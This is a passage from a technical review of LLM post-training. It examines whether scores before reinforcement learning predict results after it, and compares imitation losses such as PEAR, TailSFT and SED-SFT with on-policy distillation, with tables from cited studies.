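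Pass@64 detects abilities that barely affect accuracy. If a student solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts, its Pass@1 on that problem is 1.6%, but its estimated Pass@64 is 69%. Pass@64 also suits this tuning run because the student makes 48 attempts at each problem (three passes with 16 rollouts each), so the metric roughly measures whether the student will solve a problem at least once during tuning. Calculating it takes a lot of compute because the student has to write at least 64 long solutions per problem, but this is still much less than tuning every candidate would take.

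The success of held-out loss is more surprising, because it measures imitation. Students with lower held-out loss gained more from tuning. When Kang and colleagues predicted Mistral's final scores, held-out loss gave an R-squared of 0.79, compared with 0.57 for Pass@64 and 0.29 for Pass@1. In these experiments, the usual accuracy score was misleading partly because it did not measure how well the student imitated new solutions.

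The students that Kopiczko and colleagues trained for 32 passes may gain less from later tuning. Their accuracy rose while their held-out loss got worse, a pattern that often preceded smaller gains from tuning in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

Kang and colleagues did not use held-out loss to compare students trained on different kinds of solutions, because each kind had its own held-out examples. Ding and colleagues used the same 199 held-out solutions for all their students. Across five training sets, students with a lower minimum loss tended to have a higher final score, with a correlation between loss and score of −0.90 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.98 for Llama3.2-3B. For Qwen, Ding and colleagues estimated the final scores by fitting a curve to each tuning run and extending it to unlimited computation. For Llama, they used the highest scores the models reached.

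### Studies in which the stronger student stayed ahead

Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the fourth premise. They tuned three students built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two had been trained on different versions of the team's own dataset, and the third was DeepSeek's distilled model. The student that scored highest before tuning also scored highest afterwards, and the other two had similar scores both before and after.

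However, the advantage shrank greatly. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Liu and colleagues' stronger student began 6.6 points ahead of their weaker one and finished 1.6 points ahead. They report that scores on this test have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, even when averaged over 64 attempts per problem. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the final lead could be partly chance.

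The tuning settings could matter more than that lead. Liu and colleagues tuned the same student at three sampling temperatures, which control how random its rollouts are. After one stage of tuning, it scored 64.6 on AIME 2024 with a temperature of 0.6, 67.6 with 0.85 and 65.3 with 1.0. Their conclusion that stronger students stay ahead therefore depends on developers choosing the temperature carefully for each student.

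Ding and colleagues also found that more SFT usually helped. With 889,000 solutions, starting to tune Qwen2.5-7B early gave an estimated best possible score of 81.1, and waiting until the held-out loss levelled off raised this to 85.7. But on a smaller set of easy solutions, the estimated final score fell sharply when SFT continued until the held-out loss was more than 10% above its minimum.

The experiments also show that students with equal scores can differ in how much tuning could improve them. A student trained on 1,000 carefully chosen solutions reached about 73.8 points, while one trained on the 889,000 solutions needed about 76 times as much computation to reach the same score. But students trained on the large set had, on average, room to gain another 9.4 points from tuning, 5.7 points more than those trained on the small set.

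For Llama3.2-3B, tuning left the order of the five students unchanged.

| SFT data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 solutions | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000 easy solutions | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| 102,000 mixed solutions | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| 102,000 hard solutions | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| 889,000 solutions | 67.1 | 70.1 |

This supports the premise, but the test was easy to pass. Tuning lasted at most 200 steps and added 0.9 to 3.0 points, while some gaps between students were much larger. Even a student that was unusually hard to tune could hardly have dropped in the ranking.

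### Can developers optimise the stages separately?

A student can be a good starting point even though tuning undoes some of its imitation. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that the imitation loss can't fall during tuning if SFT has already matched the teacher exactly. They analyse a common form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting student. Its ideal result is

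new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a student that matches its teacher is right 90% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 1, tuning raises its accuracy to 96% and its imitation loss by 0.035 nats per response. With β = 0.2, accuracy reaches 99.9% and the loss rises by 0.40 nats. The loss rises because the student has stopped copying the teacher's mistakes.

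Niu and colleagues also prove that SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. This proof assumes that any substantial change to the tuned student lowers the reward, so the conclusion follows almost directly. In an experiment where Qwen3-0.6B judged whether sentences were grammatical, SFT after reinforcement learning reduced accuracy to about 67%, below the original model's accuracy of about 69%.

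These results show that each stage can partly undo the other, but they don't show whether a higher SFT score predicts a higher final score. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related conflict in models that reason about images. SFT on long solutions improved performance on difficult questions but reduced it on easy ones and made answers wordier. Reinforcement learning helped at every level of difficulty, though less than SFT on the hardest questions. Combining the two methods in several ways did not add their benefits together.

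### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement can be explained by how the better student got its higher score. Liu and colleagues raised their student's score by adding problems and solutions, and Ding and colleagues got their best results from their largest dataset. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral more solutions, its scores also rose both before and after tuning. Their strongest counterexamples came from repeating the same solutions or selecting short ones, which can raise accuracy without teaching the student to solve a wider range of problems.

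Liu and colleagues, however, found that their students improved through about five passes over the data, and they considered some overfitting helpful. Their analysis of tuning didn't compare students trained on the same dataset for two and five passes, so it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that the best number of passes may be lower if the student will be tuned later.

A student that starts 12 points ahead will probably stay ahead if tuning adds only 2 or 3 points. When students start with similar scores, differences in how much they can gain are more likely to change their ranking, so accuracy before tuning, like pretraining loss, is least useful for choosing between them.

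Longer tuning can narrow a gap, as Liu and colleagues found, but it can also let a student with better coverage benefit more from that coverage. Temperature could also affect the gap. Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for every student, while Liu and colleagues recommend adjusting it to keep rollouts moderately varied. A student that has trained on the same solutions many times may become so confident that it needs a higher temperature to explore. Raising the temperature might therefore have reduced its disadvantage in Kang and colleagues' experiments, although neither team tested this.

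Finally, base models differ in how much they need imitation. Llama3.2-3B could hardly solve any problems before SFT, so reinforcement learning had very few correct solutions to reinforce. Qwen3-4B-base could already learn from its own attempts, and SFT sometimes made it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. A developer can't assume that a rule learned on one model will apply to another.

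All of these studies tested models of at most 12 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. Within that range, the evidence favours measuring held-out loss and Pass@k at large k before choosing a student to tune. Neither measure guarantees a good choice, since students with equal Pass@k can still score differently after tuning. Both measures only help to choose among existing students, whereas methods such as PEAR and TailSFT change the imitation loss itself to produce better starting points.

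## Changing the imitation loss to prepare for tuning

A developer who wants a better starting point for tuning can keep the teacher's solutions but change how much the student learns from each part. Ordinary SFT gives every token the same weight, including tokens the student already predicts well and tokens that lead into reasoning it could never complete.

### Weighting a token by what follows it

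Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduce PEAR in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. The method reduces the weight of tokens that lead into such reasoning. If the teacher opens with a clever substitution but the student would almost never write the steps that come next, learning the opening may only lead the student to start rollouts it can't complete successfully.

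For each token, PEAR divides the student's probability by the teacher's to get a ratio, r. In a solution of T tokens, the weight of token t is the product of the ratios for all later tokens, with a slight discount for distance:

weightₜ = γ^(T − t) × rₜ₊₁ × rₜ₊₂ × … × r_T

Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.999. The student trains on each token's usual loss multiplied by the token's weight. These weights change as the student learns, but each update treats them as constants, so the student can't lower its loss by changing them.

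Here is the calculation for a solution of three tokens, ignoring the discount.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Student's probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Weight | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Weighted loss | 0.08 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

The last token always has a weight of 1, so this student first learns to finish the solution. If its probability for token 3 rose to 0.80, the weight of token 2 would rise to 1 and the weight of token 1 to 0.33. This order works against the failure described earlier, in which a small student learns to begin solutions that it can't finish.

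A token's own ratio has no effect on its weight. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its own ratio alone. After tuning, a four-billion-parameter student trained that way averaged 38% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39% for ordinary SFT and 44% for PEAR.

A simpler version gives every token in a solution the same weight, the product of all the ratios. If the teacher writes a solution with probability q and the student with probability p, the weight is p/q. On average the solution then counts in proportion to q × p/q = p, as if the student had written it. Since the training data contains only correct solutions, the average update is the same, apart from its scale, as reinforcement learning would make with a reward of 1 for those solutions and 0 for everything else. (If the data also included the teacher's wrong solutions, the updates would cancel out on average.)

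This holds only for exact weights, which are unusable on long solutions. If the ratios are typically 0.95, a token followed by 1,000 others has a weight of about 10⁻²³. PEAR therefore clips each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35 and each weight to between about 0.00005 and 148. In the example, clipping raises the weight of token 1 from 0.08 to 0.85, and it takes more than 120 unlikely tokens in a row to bring a weight down to the minimum.

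These limits let a ratio rise further above 1 than it can fall below it. For example, the earlier student writes "so" 57% of the time where the teacher writes it half the time. Without clipping, a run of such choices slowly lowers the weights of earlier tokens, but clipping makes the weights rise instead, reaching the maximum after about 200 choices. PEAR's weights therefore only loosely follow the ratios in the theory.

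Another version divides the solution into blocks and gives all the tokens in a block the same weight, based on what follows the block. After tuning on logic puzzles, a student with 1.7 billion parameters reached 45% with a separate weight for each token, 60% with blocks of four tokens, 69% with blocks of eight, and 57.5% with one weight for the whole solution, compared with 30% for ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocks of intermediate size, although most of their experiments used a separate weight for each token.

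### Nineteen students and a changed ranking

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better imitation loss gives a better final model by comparing 19 students built on Qwen3 base models. The students trained with different losses on Qwen3-8B's correct solutions to computer-generated logic puzzles, then went through identical GRPO runs. The table shows some of the results.

| Size | Imitation loss | Pass@1 before tuning | Pass@1 after tuning |
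|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Ordinary SFT | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| 1.7B | SFT with a mild penalty for leaving the base model | 10.0% | 42.8% |
| 1.7B | Only tokens the student already finds probable | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1.7B | PEAR | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| 4B | Ordinary SFT | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| 4B | Only tokens the student already finds probable | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| 4B | PEAR | 32.5% | 63.8% |

Among the four-billion-parameter students, the one that scored highest before tuning (37.5%) finished level with ordinary SFT, which had started at 10%. Training only on probable tokens came second at this size but near the bottom at the smaller one, so a loss that works well for one student can work poorly for another. PEAR wasn't reliably best either. A second PEAR student with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 32.5% before tuning to 22.5% after, below ordinary SFT.

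Most of the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests the test had 80 puzzles. With 80 puzzles, a score of 45% has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the large reversals are more trustworthy than the exact order.

Pass@k did not predict the final ranking well. Nine of the smaller students have a recorded Pass@128, and the three of them that finished highest had the three lowest values. However, some of those values are below the same student's Pass@8, which can't happen if both were measured under the same conditions. Pass@k may also predict the ranking better among students trained with the same imitation loss, as Kang and colleagues' students were.

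The next table compares PEAR with ordinary SFT after tuning. For the puzzles, the tuning stage used a different collection from the imitation stage.

| Student | Logic puzzles, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 8.4% → 13.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | not reported | 3% → 8% | 14% → 24% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model, 1.5B | not reported | 1% → 14% | 5% → 35% |
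| Qwen3, 1.7B | 13.1% → 38.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3, 4B | 49.5% → 59.8% | 7% → 15% | 21% → 35% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.3% → 61.7% | 17% → 18% | 35% → 35% |

DeepSeek's model gained most in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a larger mismatch with the teacher, since the student had already learned to reason from a model in another family. But ordinary SFT may have damaged this student unusually badly. After SFT and tuning, it solved 36% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while the similar-sized Qwen2.5 model solved 63%. Some of the gain may come from preserving skills the student already had. The largest student gained almost nothing on AIME 2025.

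PEAR needs the teacher's probability for every token, which a developer who has only the teacher's text can't calculate. Zhang and colleagues tried substituting other models' probabilities. With Qwen3-32B as the substitute, the 1.7-billion-parameter student reached the same Pass@1 as with the true probabilities, and weaker substitutes still beat ordinary SFT. But all the substitutes came from the teacher's family, and a developer learning from a closed model may not have access to a closely related model.

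### Dropping solutions the student has already learned

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, start from coverage, the requirement that repeated sampling can find good responses. Once a few attempts are enough to find a response, making it more probable does nothing for coverage and may take probability from rarer responses. TailSFT therefore moves training away from solutions that have already improved a lot:

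1. Before training, it records the initial model's average loss per token on every solution.
2. At each step, it calculates how far the loss on each solution in the batch has fallen since then.
3. It drops the solutions with the largest falls and trains on the others with the ordinary loss.

The main experiments dropped two of every eight solutions in two of the three coding datasets. In the third, and in mathematics, they gradually raised the share dropped from zero to half.

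If the loss on one solution has fallen from 1.5 to 0.9 and the loss on another from 0.3 to 0.25, TailSFT drops the first, even though its loss is still higher. It does this because the initial model already contains information about how common each response should be, and an unusual solution doesn't need to become as probable as a routine one.

Malladi and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a single problem. The expert in the theorem behaves like the initial model with the wrong responses removed. Suppose the initial model is wrong half the time and has three correct responses, including A and B. Training uses ten of the expert's responses, eight of A and two of B. The table compares ordinary SFT with two stopping rules. One stops training on a response once its probability is 1.5 times its initial value, and the other stops once the probability reaches 30%. Under both rules, the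 responses that don't need a boost keep their initial proportions to one another.

| | Expert | Initial model | Ordinary SFT | Stop at 1.5 times | Stop at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 80% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 31% |
| Response B | 18% | 9% | 20% | 13.5% | 30% |
| Response C | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Wrong | 0% | 50% | 0% | 26% | 38% |

Ordinary SFT loses response C completely because the sample didn't contain it. The fixed limit keeps C but raises B far above the expert's rate and lowers A, the expert's most likely response. The relative limit keeps every correct response within a factor of four of the expert's rate. According to the theorem, some relative limit always gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or any fixed limit, and sometimes strictly better.

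The theorem concerns only coverage and gives no way to choose a limit. In the example, the student with the relative limit is wrong 26% of the time, while ordinary SFT removes all the errors. The untrained model is within a factor of two of the expert on every correct response, so it would have good coverage without any training if the sampling budget were larger.

Malladi and colleagues first tested filtering on graphs with eight valid paths from start to goal. The initial model learned to pick any valid path. The SFT data then used one path per graph, chosen by a hidden rule that differed between two groups of graphs. Ordinary SFT gave the lowest loss and the highest Pass@1, but all three filtering rules gave a much higher Pass@8. TailSFT did slightly worse than rules that ignored the initial model. All eight paths were equally likely at the start, so the initial losses contained no useful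 information.

The main experiments used OLMo-3 7B, an open base model. TailSFT raised Pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test, with mixed effects on Pass@1. The table shows the five comparisons that continued through GRPO, with the ordinary SFT result before the TailSFT result in each. MBPP+ is a set of short Python tasks.

| SFT data and test | Pass@1 before tuning | Pass@16 before tuning | Pass@1 after tuning |
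|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 24.8%, 25.2% | 66.4%, 69.2% | 57.7%, 60.3% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7%, 4.0% | 15.2%, 18.3% | 14.4%, 15.6% |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0%, 51.4% | 74.7%, 78.8% | 69.6%, 73.5% |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4%, 54.6% | 75.3%, 78.7% | 70.5%, 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3%, 55.8% | 81.2%, 82.4% | 74.7%, 76.3% |

In all three coding comparisons, the student with the lower accuracy before tuning scored higher after it, which is direct evidence against the fourth premise. The paper's error estimates cover repeated sampling from each model but not repeated training, so they may understate the uncertainty.

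The ordinary students in the BigCode and Magicoder comparisons also had a higher learning rate, so filtering alone can't explain the differences. With equal rates, filtering raised BigCode's Pass@16 on MBPP+ by 2.1 points instead of 4.1. Halving TailSFT's learning rate and turning off the filter gave a Pass@16 of 79.5% for BigCode and 80.7% for Magicoder, both slightly above TailSFT, although Pass@1 was lower. The tuning comparison doesn't include these runs, so they might have done as well as TailSFT after tuning. In the other three comparisons, the learning rates were equal and TailSFT still finished 1.2 to 2.6 points ahead.

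TailSFT did not improve pass@16 on some tests before tuning. Pass@16 barely changed on OMEGA-500, another mathematics test. With OpenCodeInstruct data, TailSFT lowered pass@16 on two coding tests, from 86.0% to 83.2% on HumanEval+ and from 34.6% to 33.5% on LiveCodeBench.

TailSFT helped most reliably where ordinary SFT had done harm. On AIME, the base model had a Pass@16 of 20.9%, which ordinary SFT reduced to 15.2% and TailSFT to 18.3%. Malladi and colleagues propose checking for such harm in advance by estimating how much coverage ordinary SFT has lost and gained on problems the base model sometimes solves. Losses exceeded gains in 11 of the 18 combinations. TailSFT improved coverage in ten of these and made almost no difference in the other.

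### Do the two methods conflict?

PEAR compares the student with the teacher, while TailSFT compares the student with its own starting point, so they can treat the same solution in opposite ways. Once the student has become good at writing a solution, TailSFT drops it, but PEAR gives it close to full weight or more. If the student is still very unlikely to write the later steps, PEAR gives the opening very little weight, but TailSFT keeps the whole solution because its loss has hardly fallen.

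Which treatment is better depends on why the student hasn't learned the solution. If the student only needs more practice, TailSFT provides it. If the student is too small for the reasoning, that practice is wasted and could teach it to start solutions it can't finish.

The methods agree on solutions that the student can sometimes complete but hasn't improved on much. These are also the solutions that give GRPO a mixture of successes and failures. A developer could drop the well-learned solutions and apply PEAR's weights to the rest, though neither paper tests this combination.

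### Fewer passes and a loss for Pass@k

The simplest way to protect coverage is to stop training earlier. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to answer competition problems without any working. Between the first and fourth passes over the data, Pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but Pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5% because the model had become confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

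With worked solutions, training beyond one pass improved pass@64, from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three and 60.9% after five. Many of the answers are short numbers, so a model that answers directly can find some of them by varied guessing, which may explain part of the difference between worked solutions and direct answers.

The choice of examples also matters. Kang and colleagues' students gained more from tuning when their solutions were varied. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that, late in the first pass, further training on the easiest problems was already making Pass@256 worse.

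The same paper proposes a loss that targets Pass@N directly. If the student gives the correct answer with probability p, then

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This loss is the negative log of the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. With N = 1, it is the ordinary loss. With N = 64, an answer with a probability of 0.1% gets 97% of the ordinary update, one at 1% gets 72%, and one at 10% gets less than 1%. Training therefore has little effect on an answer once 64 attempts would almost certainly find it.

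For worked solutions, p has to be the probability of the final answer across all possible workings, because any single long solution is so improbable that the loss would behave like the ordinary one. The developer has to estimate p by sampling, which adds computation to training. After five passes over worked solutions, this loss gave a higher Pass@64 than the ordinary loss (64.3% compared with 60.9%) but a lower Pass@1 (7.8% compared with 9.9%).

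In theorem proving, where software checks each step, applying the loss to whole proofs raised the success rate on the MiniF2F test only from 37.4% to 38.7%. Applying it to each step and combining five models, trained to explore more or fewer options per step, gave a larger gain. Together, the five models proved 43.6% of the theorems, compared with 39.5% for one ordinary model with the same total number of attempts. None of these experiments included reinforcement learning, so they show that the loss can improve repeated sampling, but not whether it provides a better starting point for tuning.

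### Losses that preserve diversity

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the loss of variety to two features of cross-entropy. First, it takes probability from every alternative to the demonstrated token, including good ones, so training on "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely. Second, it never stops doing this. The basic form of the paper's method, GEM, takes probability only from the student's most likely token and stops once that is the demonstrated token. With repeated sampling, GEM improved Llama-3.1-8B by 5 points in chat and 8 points in coding.

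GEM did less well as preparation for tuning. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) compared it with ordinary SFT and with DFT, which reweights tokens by the student's confidence in them. The paper's method, also called SED-SFT, adds a term, (p − ½)², that discourages extreme confidence, but only at tokens where several continuations are plausible under the student model. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

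| Imitation loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 43.3 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| DFT | 54.2 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 37.7 |

DFT was 11 points ahead of ordinary SFT on Qwen before tuning and slightly behind afterwards. It also produced the least varied text of the four. But GEM's text was more varied than ordinary SFT's, and its students still finished behind after tuning, so variety alone isn't enough to prepare a model for tuning. A model can gain variety by spreading probability onto wrong numbers as easily as onto alternative methods. *Learning While Staying Curious* (2026) warns that simply rewarding randomness flattens the probabilities without making exploration more useful.

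SED-SFT's advantage is small and depends on its settings. Its extra term is weak enough that the combined loss at each token is still lowest at p = 1, so the term slows the growth of confidence but does not cap it. For Llama, the method scored 37.7 when about 30% of tokens were eligible for the extra term, but only 35.7, the same as ordinary SFT, when the share was about 20% or 50%.

### What the tests cover

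The students in these tuning experiments had at most eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues applied GEM to models of up to 70 billion, but they measured repeated sampling instead of later reinforcement learning. A larger student can represent more of its teacher's reasoning, so it may need PEAR's correction less. PEAR's smaller gains on the largest Qwen3 model are consistent with this, but that student's teacher was the same size and from the same family, which could also explain them.

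The tasks are mostly mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. In the main exception, Zhang and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student to follow instructions. After tuning, the student trained with PEAR scored 58% on the IFEval benchmark, compared with 37% for the one trained with ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues leave rewards learned from human preferences to future work.

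## Teacher feedback on the student's own outputs

PEAR and TailSFT change how much a student learns from each part of a solution, but the teacher still writes the solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes them and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each token. The student therefore trains on the kind of text it will have to continue when it is used, including its own mistakes.

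### How it works

Each training step has three parts:

1. The student samples a complete response to a problem.
2. At every position, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. The update moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.

The teacher doesn't generate any text, so its part takes fairly little compute, and the developer doesn't need to know the right answer.

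Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe three versions. The most common one scores only the token the student wrote, using the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The diffuse student from the first section would get these scores for its openings to 2x + 5 = 13:

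| | "Subtract" | "Divide" | "Add" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Student's probability | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Score | +0.36 | +0.34 | −3.40 |

The average score, weighted by how often the student writes each opening, is −0.78. This is the negative of the student's reverse KL, so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL. The other two versions compare the models' probabilities for the student's k most likely tokens or for the whole vocabulary. Both reduce noise but take more memory. In Li and colleagues' tests, scoring one sampled token worked about as well as comparing 4, 16 or 64.

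If the student does add 5 to both sides, the teacher's probabilities for the next step can show it how to recover.

The update resembles GRPO's, except that every token has its own weight. The student can therefore learn from a problem even if all its attempts fail, and it doesn't need several attempts to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* that, for the same total number of attempts, one attempt at each of many problems gave better accuracy than two or eight at each of fewer problems.

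### From translation to reasoning models

*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) adapted DAgger, a robotics method in which an expert corrects the student's own actions, to students that translated or summarised text. Training began with a fixed dataset because an untrained student writes nonsense. The student's own outputs then gradually replaced the examples in that dataset.

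The method works only if the teacher gives good feedback on imperfect text. To test this, Lin and colleagues had a large translation model complete a small model's partial translations. The small model alone scored 28.6 BLEU and the large one 33.8. The combined translations scored 31.4, so the large model could make up about half the difference.

With 170,000 German–English sentence pairs, a student that trained partly on its own translations scored 34.1 BLEU, compared with 33.0 for one that trained on a fixed set of the teacher's translations. With 4.5 million English–German pairs, the advantage mostly disappeared. The student that trained on the fixed set scored 24.9, and students that trained partly on their own translations, using two versions of the method, scored 24.6 and 25.3.

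Two later methods, GKD and MiniLLM, applied the idea to large language models. Song and Zheng explain that GKD lets developers vary the share of student-written text and the choice of divergence separately. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over whole responses, so the update for an early token also depends on how far the text after it departs from the teacher.

By 2026 the technique was common among leading developers. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. The technique usually follows ordinary imitation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes small models that learn first from their teachers' responses and then from feedback on their own responses.

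The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning using AIME 2024 scores. Both methods started from the same eight-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on its teachers' outputs.

| Further training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

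*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the saving to the teacher's feedback on every token. But the 1,800 GPU-hours can't include the compute used to produce the much larger teacher, so the comparison applies only to developers who already have one. The gain in Pass@64 is also just one problem out of 30.

Wang and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation gives a student new abilities. Their distilled students clearly outperformed the base model with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the gap narrowed as attempts rose towards 1,024. They conclude that the method mostly helps a student find solutions it could already reach.

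Training on student-written text isn't always necessary. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), well-tuned training on the teachers' text combined several specialists' abilities about as well as on-policy distillation did. Specialists often share a base model with the student, so the student is more likely to be able to represent their behavior. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary imitation also requires that the student can represent the teacher.

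### Whose text, and which divergence

On-policy distillation usually changes both whose text the models are compared on and how their differences are measured, which makes the two easy to confuse. Over whole responses, forward KL averages over the teacher's text and reverse KL over the student's. But at any single position, a developer can calculate either divergence, whoever wrote the preceding text, so there are four possible combinations of text source and divergence.

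The training text determines where the student gets feedback, and the divergence determines which differences from the teacher matter most there. Forward KL mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. If the student could match the teacher everywhere, all four combinations of text and divergence would lead to the same model.

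Neither choice makes the loss measure accuracy. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the reverse KL was 0.15 for student Y, 0.57 for student X and 0.80 for the student that always answers correctly in wording A. Student Y would therefore score best under on-policy distillation, although it is the least accurate of the three.

The always-correct student would get a negative score for every response it wrote, because it writes wording A more often than the teacher does. If it had a small chance of writing the other responses, training it until it matched the teacher would lower its accuracy from nearly 100% to the teacher's 90%.

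### Preparing a student for tuning

*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning. It compared three copies of a Qwen3-8B student, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The first copy had no preparation. The second went through SFT on the teacher's verified solutions to problems from a set of 100,000, and the third went through on-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same set. All three then had the same GRPO-style tuning on 17,000 other problems.

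The table gives average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks before and after tuning. Pass@1 and Pass@64 come from a separate pre-tuning test on 1,024 of the tuning problems.

| Starting point | Before tuning | After tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base student | 36.5 | 51.9 | 18.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 | 29.3% | 77.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 19.3% | 80.0% |

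The SFT student had the highest average before tuning and the lowest afterwards, which contradicts the fourth premise. On-policy distillation improved the base student by only half a point before tuning, but the lead grew to more than seven points after tuning, and the distilled student finished first on all eight benchmarks.

Pass@64 couldn't have predicted this, because it was almost the same for the base and distilled students. GRPO learns only from groups of responses that contain both right and wrong answers, and the two students also had similar shares of these (53.5% and 54.4% of eight-response groups). The SFT student had the lowest pass@64, but the difference could be chance. Pass@64 may therefore not predict results across different kinds of preparation as well as it did in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

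A second experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, which also process images, and averaged scores over 20 benchmarks. The distilled student's advantage was smaller, with scores after tuning of 63.0 for the distilled student, 61.7 for the base student and 61.3 for the SFT student. They had ranked in the same order before tuning.

Dong and colleagues used this pair to compare all four combinations of text and divergence:

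| Text | Divergence | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | Reverse KL | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Student's | Forward KL | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Teacher's | Reverse KL | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Teacher's | Forward KL | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Training on the student's text was better with either divergence. On that text, reverse KL was slightly ahead before tuning, but forward KL was ahead after tuning, both on average and on 14 of the 20 benchmarks. Both students had a Pass@64 of 92.7% before tuning, so this measure again did not predict which would do better afterward.

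Dong and colleagues hypothesize that on-policy distillation moves the student towards better lines of reasoning while leaving alternatives for reinforcement learning to explore. In the text experiment, the distilled student's probabilities for likely next tokens were the closest to the teacher's. The SFT student agreed with the teacher slightly more often on the single most likely token, but it was much more certain at words such as "therefore" and "instead", where its entropy was 0.24 nats, compared with 1.05 for the distilled student.

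Keeping alternatives open can't be the whole explanation, because the base student was almost as uncertain (0.97 nats) and finished seven points lower. Dong and colleagues didn't test closeness and uncertainty separately. They also stopped tuning when a run showed signs of instability, so some students may have trained longer than others. If on-policy distillation made tuning more stable, that could explain part of its advantage.

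In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues give further evidence that forward KL preserves variety. They added forward KL to the usual reverse KL only where the teacher was uncertain. Pass@8 rose by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 for one with 1.7 billion, and 5.1 for one with 4 billion.

### Better teachers that don't help

A teacher's score poorly predicts how much a student will learn from it. Li and colleagues tried two teachers for DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. With JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B but didn't improve the student at all.

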